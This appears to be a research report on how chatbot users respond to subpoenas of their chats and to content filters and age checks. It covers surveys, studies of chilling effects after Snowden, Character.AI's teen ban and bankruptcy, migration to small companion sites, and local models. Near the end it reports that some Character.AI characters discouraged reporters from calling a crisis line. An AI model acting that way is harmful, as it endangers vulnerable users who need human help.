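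At least one survey found less disclosure. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which people rarely reported sharing identifying details or information about their health and beliefs. Some people may not think of discussing a health problem in general terms as sharing health data.

### Non-users, quitters and a preference for lawyers

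The best survey of people who avoid chatbots altogether is Pew's. It is a nonprofit with no AI or privacy product to sell, and it surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, in a sample designed to represent the whole US adult population. About half never used chatbots, and they rated five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
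| Worried about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust the answers | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The 54% amounts to about 28% of all US adults, but privacy was not the only obstacle for some of them. People could choose several reasons, and at least 14% of non-users named both privacy and lack of interest as major ones. Concern about "personal information" also covers advertising, AI training and hackers, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about courts. Better privacy might not win many of these people over. In an April 2026 survey by F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, 51.4% of non-users said they would stay away even with a strong security guarantee.

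*People are quitting ChatGPT and Gemini over privacy concerns* (Mehrotra, 2026) bases its claim on a Malwarebytes survey, *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026). In that survey, 43% of respondents said they had stopped using ChatGPT and 42% said they had stopped using Gemini. Malwarebytes sells security and privacy products, and all 1,235 respondents were readers of its newsletter. The company acknowledges that they are probably more privacy-conscious than most people. In the same survey, 44% said they had stopped using Instagram and 49% TikTok, which gives some idea of how unusual this group is. Malwarebytes did not report whether the former ChatGPT users gave up chatbots or switched to an alternative such as Claude or a local model.

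Of these surveys, only Kolmogorov Law's links a reaction directly to legal exposure. 51% of the AI users it surveyed said that knowing about the risk of a subpoena would make them "much more likely" to see a human lawyer rather than ask ChatGPT. Nothing in the published results suggests that people would take the question to another model. The sponsor is a California law firm, as the Southern Maryland Chronicle points out, and it earns money when people hire lawyers.

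The firm concluded that awareness could halve AI's role as a "digital lawyer", but the answer doesn't support this. People who say they would be more likely to see a lawyer may not do so when it can cost hundreds of dollars an hour. In a British survey of 1,428 people with recent legal disputes, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for a dispute, against 10% of those aged 55 to 64, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. The examples respondents shared were mostly common, stressful problems that legal aid does not cover. If fear of a subpoena put these people off chatbots, many would probably end up with no advice.

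### People with more to fear

National surveys combine people who face very different risks. Interviews can't show how common a fear is, but they show that some users worry specifically about the law. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, nine participants worried about government access to their conversations. Some thought a system might flag a chat as criminal because of the user's state or certain keywords. Twelve participants raised legal concerns about abortion. Others saw little risk, and one described such a user as "just a normal human being asking about sexual and reproductive health."

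A participant in *I had nobody to turn to* was afraid that a chatbot might be "hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people." This person seems to have feared surveillance rather than a court order in a particular case. OpenAI's published figures on how rarely it hands over chats might not offer much reassurance, because someone who fears a secret connection has no reason to believe them.

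One participant interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, described switching services. They used Claude "almost exclusively" for mental health and wellness, citing ChatGPT's reputation and what they saw as Anthropic's better privacy protections. This participant moved to another monitored service rather than to an unmonitored model.

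### Searches and reading after the Snowden disclosures

Records of what people did are better evidence than their answers to surveys, and the best-known records are of behavior after the Snowden disclosures. The disclosures revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA collected data from nine American internet companies. People learned that a company whose service they used every day could pass on what they wrote, much as chatbot users do when they read about a court order.

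Alex Marthews, a privacy activist, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, examined whether people then avoided Google searches that might look suspicious. They took words from a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and added personally embarrassing words and neutral ones for comparison. Their data came from Google Trends, a public record of what people search for, according to Tucker's letter in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reports that US searches for the words that might interest the government fell slightly, while searches overall kept growing. StatsChat called the change small but definite, and said that reports of Americans no longer searching for forbidden words wildly exaggerated it.

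According to Priceonomics's account of the study, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment," although people in other countries did. A parent's question to a chatbot about an old drinking problem is also personally sensitive, but unlikely to interest a spy agency. If Americans cut back only on searches they connected to the government's concerns, news about chats being used in court might make people careful about discussing crime and lawsuits with chatbots, while they go on discussing their health and relationships as before.

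Google's public data show a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, so Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. Penney followed 48 English-language articles on topics related to terrorism, with more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Using an interrupted time series, Penney fitted one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then tested for a sudden drop or a change of direction. Views fell by nearly 30%, according to a 2016 summary, also titled *Chilling Effects*, by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. The drop was larger for topics that people in a separate survey considered especially private.

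This method cannot easily separate out the effects of other events at about the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles on terrorism, and part of the later fall could be that interest wearing off. The 30% also applies to a small set of articles chosen because they were likely to worry people, so it is not a reason to expect a drop of that size in chatbot use as a whole.

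### A randomized experiment on self-censorship

An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance news from everything else in the news that month. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) ran one for *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, using a sample of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland that matched the online population by gender, age and education. They use "dataveillance" to mean the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces.

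Over six weeks in autumn 2023, participants received 19 prompts, one every three days. Each prompt contained a short notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned tracking, and otherwise got a version on the same topic that didn't. One ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states. Its tracking version covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used in connection with those bans, a topic close to legal exposure. Participants believed the study was about online news.

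After each article, the researchers measured up to three things:

| Activity | Measure | Effect of the tracking version |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion online | Comfort on a scale from 1 to 5 | Down 0.17 points |
| Searching for related information | Whether the person agreed to search and pasted in a link | Odds down 13% |
| Disclosing personal information | Whether the person answered a personal question or said they weren't comfortable answering | Odds down 23% |

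All three effects were statistically significant but small. If 80% of people would search for something after an ordinary article, a 13% drop in the odds means about 78% would do so after one about tracking. By the same calculation, the share would fall from 80% to about 75% for the personal question.

The effects were also mostly short-lived. Participants who by chance received more articles about tracking over the six weeks ended up less comfortable with searching, but not clearly less comfortable with sharing opinions or disclosing information. So a news story about chats being used in court might make people careful that evening without changing their habits.

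The experiment may understate self-censorship. The articles about tracking raised participants' sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, because most already felt watched. The study measured the effect of one more article and can't show how much people hold back all the time. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they were less guarded in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university running it. On the other hand, the researchers excluded two of the 19 topics because the tracking articles on them did not make people feel more watched, which could make the remaining effects look slightly stronger. Participants also did not use a chatbot and could not react by choosing a different service.

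More knowledge may not lead to more caution. Festic and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder with 500 Austrian students, most of them women, in which teaching participants about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior. If that also holds for chatbots, telling users about subpoenas might change fewer habits than the surveys suggest.

### Students with a simulated ChatGPT

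The closest thing to such an experiment on chatbots is very small. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students an imitation of ChatGPT connected to one of OpenAI's models. The students wrote emails, summarized text and searched long documents that contained names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. They did not know the study was about privacy.

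In the first session, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In similar tasks a few days later, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever they tried to send certain personal details. It highlighted the details and let the students remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with invented ones. It also gave quick access to the setting that stops OpenAI from training on a user's chats. The students protected much more personal information in this session, sometimes including details that the panel had not highlighted.

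In a follow-up, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said the experience had made them think more about privacy and be more cautious. One reported removing or faking private data before sending prompts. These are self-reports, and the researchers' interest in privacy was obvious by then, which may have influenced the answers.

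The study used ten students and invented data, so it can't give a reliable effect size. Every student also used the version without the panel first, so practice may explain some of the change. The study does suggest that a reminder at the moment of typing can make people edit a prompt and still send it, but the panel did not mention courts. None of the studies described here ran a proper test of the hypothesis, which would tell a random half of chatbot users about subpoenas and then record what they asked and which services they opened.

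### When people did switch

Past scandals suggest how many people leave a service and how many stay but become more careful. In 2018, newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a book by Penney, cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users a few months later. Because of the scandal, 25% said they censored their own Facebook posts and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. After the Snowden leaks, about a third of the Americans who had heard the news said they had changed their internet or phone habits. About 13% avoided certain terms online, according to Strategic Study India.

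Those findings are also self-reported. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used US data from May 2013 to January 2014 to check whether people actually switched to privacy tools. Tor, a free network that hides a user's location and browsing, was an obvious choice for anyone worried about the NSA, and The Washington Post had recommended it. Its US user numbers rose by up to 10%, but only between the third and fifth weeks, and by no more than 15,000 people. Anonymox, a browser add-on that hides the user's IP address, showed no jump. Interest in privacy soon returned to its earlier level or below, even though media coverage continued.

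Much of Preibusch's other evidence came from Microsoft products, including Bing. Microsoft was one of the companies named in the PRISM reports, and its users may not be typical of people who worry about privacy. The Tor figures don't have that problem because they came from Tor's own network.

Searches on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, began to increase strongly in June 2013, according to *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations* (Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo, 2020). The study used traffic data from 2012 to 2015. It counted searches rather than users, so it can't show how many people switched to DuckDuckGo or whether they stopped using Google.

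The difference between Tor and DuckDuckGo fits the choice rule. Switching search engines takes a few seconds and reduces quality only slightly, so even a modest gain in privacy can be worth it. Tor requires a separate program and slows browsing. A local model is more like Tor in this respect. If chatbot users behave as web users did in 2013, most of those who move will pick a service that opens in a browser.

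### Which of the four reactions each study measured

| Evidence | Type of evidence | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo, Tran and colleagues | Own reports of past chats | Carrying on |
| Pew Research Center | Reasons for not using chatbots | Staying away |
| Kolmogorov Law, in KVIA | Stated intention | Asking a lawyer instead |
| Malwarebytes | Own reports of quitting | Stopping or moving, with no way to tell which |
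| Marthews and Tucker, Penney | Search and page-view data | Probably self-censorship |
| Festic and colleagues | Randomized experiment | Self-censorship |
| Nezhad and colleagues | Observed chats | Carrying on, then self-censorship after a warning |
| Preibusch | Usage data | Moving to privacy tools, briefly and in small numbers |
| Rosso and colleagues | Usage data | Moving to another search engine |
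| *Engagement-Optimized Care* | One interview | Moving to another monitored chatbot |

The entry for Marthews and Tucker and for Penney reads "probably" because each study's data cover only one website. Someone who stopped searching for a term on Google may have given up on the question or switched to DuckDuckGo, and Google's figures would look the same either way. Chatbot companies' usage figures have the same weakness. If people stopped asking ChatGPT about their lawsuits, OpenAI could see the drop in its logs but couldn't tell whether they had hired a lawyer or installed a local model.

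## Content rules and age checks as reasons to leave

Plaintiffs can demand chats from a chatbot company, as the newspapers did from OpenAI, and can also sue the company over the chats themselves. A company that may have to pay damages for a conversation with a teenager has good reason to filter more topics and check its users' ages. Users notice these changes as soon as they log in, even if they don't know that their chats can be subpoenaed.

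In the choice rule, a stricter filter raises *F*, because a rival may answer what the current service now refuses. An age check raises *P*, because someone who leaves doesn't have to upload a driver's license. The check may also increase the user's legal exposure. If the company or its contractor keeps a record of the ID, police and opposing lawyers can match the account to a person more easily than if they had only a throwaway email address.

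New restrictions usually affect far more people than the lawsuits behind them, because a company can't predict which conversations will end up in court. Character.AI is the main example, although its money problems make it hard to say how much of what followed was due to legal pressure.

### Character.AI's filters and the first lawsuits

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, mostly ones that its users have written. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, report that it has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. They analyzed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts and found two main uses, intimate roleplay and storytelling in imagined settings. Limits on romance and violence therefore affect much of what people use the service for.

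The company filtered content well before anyone sued it over a death. In March 2023, Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the company had recently removed pornographic content, though a spokesperson said it had never supported any. In June 2024, users complained that their characters had become repetitive and ignored romantic prompts, according to 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*. One wrote that the filter kept interrupting even though they didn't use the site for "spicy things." The company denied making major changes but said it was always running tests.

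404 Media describes frustrated users of Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT who were already building their own chatbots on Chub.ai, a site for sharing characters that run on open-weight models without the usual restrictions. 404 Media adds that such sites were harder to use, which probably kept many others from switching.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. The case, since settled, was the first of its kind, according to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Another complaint followed in Texas that December.

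Character.AI introduced a tool that gives parents some insight into their children's use, filtered the characters available to teenagers, limited romantic conversations and added notices about time spent. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said these measures had already lost the company much of its under-18 user base, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. This is some of the more direct evidence that restrictions drive users away, because Anand could see the company's own data. But he gave no number, and as the head of a company accused of harming children, he had an interest in suggesting that few children still used it.

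### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations by November 25. Until then, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would gradually shrink. They would keep other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company attributed the change at least partly to questions from regulators, according to Fortune (2025).

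The company planned to identify teenagers with its own software, which estimates age from a user's behavior, and with outside services such as Persona. If those failed, it would use facial recognition and ID checks. An adult whom the software mistook for a teenager might therefore have to show identification to continue.

Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* collects reactions from the service's main Reddit forum. A user who claimed to be 20 refused to put an ID "into a chatbot site", called this the end of Character.AI for them, and asked why anyone would risk identity theft for a replaceable app. Others pointed to recent data leaks at the messaging service Discord and the dating-safety app Tea. These privacy objections to an age check concern hackers and identity thieves, and none of the quoted users mentioned courts or police.

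In an October 2026 court filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia said that the ban covered only users the company correctly identified as minors and that people could get around it. The ban also didn't cover a feature called Stories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Teenagers who pass for adults can keep using the service, so evasion may reduce the number who move to another one.

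The ban did not end the company's legal trouble. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought a case over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

### Filters, ads and cheaper models in 2026

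Adults noticed further changes in 2026. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* lists new filters, age verification that it calls invasive, tighter limits on free use and ads throughout the app. The company also replaced several well-liked models with a set called PipSqueak 2. The main forum had hundreds of complaints, and at least five other forums were devoted to finding alternatives or opposing the changes.

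Some complaints were about changes that may be a response to lawsuits, such as the filter against sexual content. Others were about ads, which aren't a response to lawsuits, and many of the angriest comments were about the quality of PipSqueak 2. In the choice rule, worse characters lower *Q*, the quality a user gives up by leaving. A user may then move to a service with looser rules because it writes better dialogue, and may see the looser rules as a bonus or even a drawback.

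Money explains a good part of this. Character.AI's spending on computing fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company saved money by using cheaper hardware and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It said that legal costs had contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

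### Traffic before and after the ban

The published user numbers appear to show a large fall:

| Monthly or active users | Where the figure comes from | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 million | A venture capitalist's post, quoted by 404 Media | Mid-2024, before the ban |
| Over 20 million | Kieserman and colleagues | Before the ban |
| More than 20 million | The attorneys general, in October 2026 | Unclear |
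| About 12 million | The new chief executive's sworn declaration, in October 2026 | Unclear |

A drop from 20 million to 12 million users would be 40%. The 12 million is probably the most reliable figure, since the chief executive, Colin Adams, gave it in a sworn declaration and a company looking for a buyer has no reason to understate its audience. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the declaration does not specify whether the company counted these users before or after the ban. The earlier figures may also count users differently.

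Going by the ages people gave, the ban alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large. The attorneys general cite company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. If all of those users had left, and active users had the same age mix, the service would have lost about a tenth of its US audience. But the attorneys general think the company probably misclassified many other minors as adults, so the true share could be much higher.

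Revenue rose over the same period. According to Rijo, monthly ad revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions reached $2.8 million. This doesn't rule out a large loss of users, because teenagers may rarely have paid and the company was showing more ads to everyone who remained.

If users left for a competitor, its traffic should have grown. *JanitorAI*, a page in a directory of AI tools, reports that visits to the roleplay site of that name rose from 130.2 million in November 2025 to 138.2 million in December, just after the ban took effect. That is a 6% increase, but December is a day longer, so daily visits rose by less than 3%. School holidays could explain that. The directory also gives no method for measuring traffic, so these figures are little evidence that many users moved to JanitorAI.

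On December 2, 2026, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will get existing users' accounts and chat histories, except those of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

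A sale of Character.ai could lead to more age checks. The attorneys general want any buyer to check ages without relying only on the birthdate a user enters, and to give all users a chance to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine such conditions. The states have reserved the right to object to a sale that doesn't meet them.

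### Small companion sites that recruit former users

The most detailed evidence on where Character.AI's users went comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms and interviewed four developers who had built their own. It found that after the teen ban, Reddit threads filled with teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them.

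| Site and developer | Size or audience | How it found or kept users | Who reads the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCharacter, Minh Luong, London | 100,000 users | Reddit comments and paid TikTok influencers | Luong read many of them |
| Seewa AI, Noé Campo, Paris | Nearly 400 users | Reddit and Discord | Campo can read all of them |
| HereHaven, Dennis Colley, Canada | Core users "16 to 25, give or take" | Openly targets people leaving Character.AI | Not reported |
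| AICHIKI, Rudolf Fancsiki, Romania | Not reported | Promotion on Reddit | Fancsiki and his wife review flagged chats |

Luong gained the first 10,000 users by commenting on a few Reddit posts by hand and paying a handful of influencers. Luong said these users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. Colley said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting Seewa.

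These numbers suggest that one person with no marketing department can easily recruit dissatisfied users, because they gather in public forums and ask for recommendations. A site that opens in a browser also keeps *C*, the cost of switching, close to zero for the user, apart from the characters and chat history left behind.

Many of the platforms asked for no verifiable proof of age, and users often only had to tick a box. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one seeking a "perfect suicide partner." OpenCharacter collected no data on age, but Luong thought its users were "on the younger side" and that most chats were romantic or sexual roleplay. It also let users connect models of their choice, including uncensored ones. Fancsiki had raised AICHIKI's declared minimum age from 13 to 16 but said stronger checks would only drive users away.

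People who moved to these sites for privacy made a bad choice. Seewa promised users that all conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion. Neither was true. Campo read chats and could see every uploaded photo, about a third of which the site had tagged as intimate. "It's scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data," Campo told the Bureau, and said everything needed encrypting as soon as possible.

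Users also remained legally exposed. A court can order a solo developer to produce stored chats, just as it can order OpenAI to, and a solo developer is less likely to have lawyers to contest the order. OpenCharacter has also been sold, and the Bureau does not name the buyer.

Whether these sites are unmonitored depends on the developer. Fancsiki reviews flagged chats, and Campo's moderation tool flagged one conversation as possible child sexual abuse material. Luong found some of what people did on OpenCharacter "quite disturbing," but the Bureau doesn't report that Luong acted on it. That is close to the worst combination, in which a stranger can read the chats and nobody reliably intervenes.

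The interviews cannot show what share of Character.AI's users moved. Even if all of OpenCharacter's users came from Character.AI, the first 10,000 would be 0.05% of an audience of 20 million, and all 100,000 would be 0.5%. There are dozens of such sites, and the larger uncensored ones may have attracted many more people. But the developers supplied their own figures, and a person can have accounts on several sites while still using Character.AI. The Bureau doesn't say when OpenCharacter's first users arrived, so they may have left because of the earlier filters rather than the teen ban.

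Total traffic to companion sites can't show whether content rules and age checks lead people to leave stricter services. A study linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, estimated that people in the UK make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 of these sites. Demand is therefore large, but one user can account for dozens of visits, and the total doesn't separate people who left a stricter service from people who never used one.

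A few users may be doing more than switching to another website. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some are forming communities to teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. People who run local models also complain about filters, but these users started with companion apps. Restrictions on those apps could therefore lead people to uncensored models they would never otherwise have looked for.

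### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In early February 2023, nearly three years before Character.AI restricted teenagers, the companion app Replika stopped letting adults engage in erotic roleplay with its chatbots. Replika had 2 million users at the time, including 250,000 paying subscribers. A subscription cost $69.99 a year and let the user make the chatbot a romantic partner.

Italy's data protection agency banned Replika that same month, citing reports that children and emotionally fragile people could get sexual content. Chief executive Eugenia Kuyda told Tong that neither the ban nor pressure from investors influenced the decision, and that the company wanted to set safety and ethical standards. The timing suggests a link to the ban, and a company has reason to deny that it acted because of a regulator, but Kuyda may be right. If so, Replika's content rule didn't come from legal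 pressure.

Users were extremely upset. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" a Replika chatbot called Lily Rose and was devastated when it began to reject him. On an online forum for users in the same position, he met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to roleplay with each other by text, which replaced part of what Replika had removed.

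Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that sexual roleplay had been part of the business model. By then he ran a competing chatbot company, which could benefit if Replika's customers left. In late March 2023, Replika restored erotic roleplay for people who had joined before February. Those users would have had no need to leave if they had waited two months, which is one reason not to treat a burst of angry posts as a count of departures. The reversal also suggests that a restriction is easier to lift when it doesn't stem from a court case.

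### Adult websites and banned image models

The effects of age checks on pornography sites can be measured better, because US states introduced the checks at different times. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, while some competitors ignored the laws. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in states that had passed such laws with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of states that had not, used to estimate what would have happened without the law.

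Searches for Pornhub fell by about half. Searches for XVideos, which did not comply with the age-check laws, rose by nearly half, and searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by about a quarter. These are the clearest signs of displacement among the cases here. But the percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. The study also counted searches, not people, and couldn't distinguish the teenagers the laws aim to keep out from adults who didn't want to show ID.

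Chatbot users may move less readily than users of video sites. One video site is much like another, but a companion chatbot has a personality and a shared history that a user may have spent years building. However, Character.AI's ban removed the conversations themselves for the teenagers it affected, so they had less reason to stay.

A ban on downloadable models can fail even if nobody looks for a new service. Civitai is a marketplace for open-weight image models and for small add-on files that adapt them to a particular style or face. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to depict real people. That July, the journalist Emanuel Maiberg reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

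A saved image model keeps working after a ban and can be posted again, whereas a Character.AI character stops working when the company removes it. People determined to keep a banned model could evidently do so, but re-uploaded files may have become harder for casual users to find, and their number doesn't measure how many people use them.

### Protection for the users who stay

A restriction can drive some people to worse services and still do more good than harm. Suppose a share *m* of teenagers moves to a riskier site after a ban, and each of them suffers extra harm *h*. The others each gain a benefit *b* from no longer having open-ended chats. The ban reduces harm overall if

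(1 − *m*) × *b* > *m* × *h*.

If moving does three times as much harm as staying away does good, the ban does more good than harm if fewer than a quarter of teenagers move. Nobody has measured *m*, *b* or *h* for Character.AI, so the ratio is only an illustration, but it shows why a list of sites that recruit former users isn't enough to determine whether the ban was a mistake.

Some teenagers thought the ban would help them. One minor quoted in Harrison Dupré's account of the forum called the app a drug, said they had tried to quit and couldn't, and wrote, "Having it taken away is for the better." Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates also praised the ban, but it raises questions about the age checks.

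Filters may also keep some adults. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Character.AI users complained when chatbots became inappropriately sexual or violent, although many others wanted more such content. Those who complained might have left if the company had loosened its rules. Their complaints attract less attention than posts about quitting, and people who want fewer limits are easy to find on forums about alternatives.

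Anand said he accepted that some users might leave because of the ban. The company hoped that videos, stories and other game-like features would keep many teenagers, and Anand didn't rule out bringing back typed conversations once the technology was safer.

The teenagers who move are probably not typical, which weakens this defense. One wrote on the forum that they were severely depressed, had spent 13 hours a day on Character.AI and felt they needed it. Someone that dependent has more reason to look for a replacement than a teenager who opens the app once a week, and may be harmed more by a site where the only age check is a tickbox. In the formula, *h* could then be much larger than *b*, so even a small *m* would matter.

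How much users lose by moving also depends on how safe Character.AI was. Shortly after Garcia sued, reporters at Futurism found many chatbots there devoted to suicide, some of which claimed expertise in preventing it. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and it discouraged them from calling a crisis line, according to Harrison Dupré. Kieserman and colleagues told the company about a character described as a "pedophile," but it was still online several months later.

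## What local, anonymous and offshore services protect against

Leaving a large company doesn't guarantee privacy, because some developers of small companion sites could read every chat. The privacy an alternative offers depends on who receives the text, who keeps a copy and who can decrypt it. Whether anyone can still detect misuse or refuse to help with it is a separate question.

### Local models and what they cost

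If a user runs a model locally, a subpoena or warrant to a provider produces nothing. Investigators can still find the logs by searching the user's home, which is how they found Heppner's chats.

The price of the computer depends on the size of the model, because the model's parameters have to fit in memory. Hobbyists shrink models by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits per parameter, Google's Gemma 4 31B needs about 16 GB for its 31 billion parameters alone, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB. Many laptops don't have enough memory for Gemma, and very few have enough for gpt-oss.

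For a larger local setup, Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, prices a pair of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machines at about $10,000. Bednar expects them to feel dated after two years, which works out to about $417 a month, plus $40 to $60 for electricity. Renting a cheap model such as DeepSeek's from a host costs well under $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the owner would have to process more than half a billion tokens a month to break even. Someone who has 100 exchanges a day of 2,000 tokens each uses 6 million a month and would pay a host less than $6.

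The gap in quality also depends on the machine. Bednar calls a recent DeepSeek model "genuinely good," but that model needs hardware of this kind. People who use the laptop they already own have to run a much smaller model, so they lose more quality than the difference between the best open-weight and best closed models.

### Why people on r/LocalLLaMA run their own models

Some people put up with all this, and the best evidence on why comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open-weight models. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic and picked out heavily discussed ones. One researcher then read 134 posts and 2,270 comments and labeled the themes. (Another passage in the paper gives 124 posts.)

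Members often wanted more control, complaining that companies updated hosted models without notice and broke prompts that had worked before. One didn't want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data," and another, who worked with therapy patients, needed to keep their conversations confidential. Members also liked being able to experiment without keeping track of their usage. Many disliked the filters on hosted models, which one compared to "a dull knife that can't cut," and used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic roleplay.

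The researchers applied the label for tinkering 284 times, cost 144, privacy 129, roleplay 42 and censorship 34. These are counts of passages rather than people. Of the privacy passages, 22 were about the trade-off with convenience. In one, a member predicted that local models would never become popular because casual users "don't care about privacy but care about convenience."

The list of themes doesn't include courts, subpoenas or police. The closest is a comment that running a model locally was easier than getting the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside company handles patient data. That concerns legal compliance rather than the risk of a chat being used in a lawsuit.

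The study can't rule out fear of courts as a motive, because its data end more than three months before the May 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats. It also excluded posts that were only about closed models, where someone leaving ChatGPT might have explained why. But it does show that people had plenty of reasons to run models at home before the order, so growth in local use since then is not, by itself, evidence that legal exposure drove it.

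Difficult setup put people off. One member tried to install the program Ollama, found no Windows version, learned that it ran from a command line and gave up, calling it "a usability nightmare." Others found open-weight models weaker in general, especially in languages such as Finnish. These complaints are almost two years old or older, and some are probably out of date.

Members disagreed about whether running models locally saves money. One had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, not counting hardware, and put the cheapest hosted price at $400. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run nonstop for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Local models are therefore cheap mainly for people who bought a powerful computer for another reason, such as gaming.

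Some members used both kinds of service. As the choice rule predicts, one used a local model for sensitive topics and ChatGPT when they "just want quick answers for not important things."

### Relays that hide who is asking

A relay forwards a prompt to a model company without passing on who sent it. Duck.ai, the best-known example, removes the IP address and other identifying data, so OpenAI or Anthropic sees a request from DuckDuckGo. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the model companies have agreed to delete each prompt and reply immediately and never to train on them.

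However, OpenAI and Anthropic may hold a chat in short-term memory for up to an hour to save computing costs, and Anthropic may keep chats where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, updated in November 2026, allows retention for up to 30 days, with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. It also includes a model host, together.ai, that is missing from the help page's list. One of the two documents is probably out of date, so 30 days is the safer assumption.

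DuckDuckGo does learn something from the chats. It matches each prompt to a similar one from a public collection of chatbot conversations and keeps the public one instead of the user's. It also has the model sort a random sample of messages into about 40 broad topics, such as health or coding, and then discards the text.

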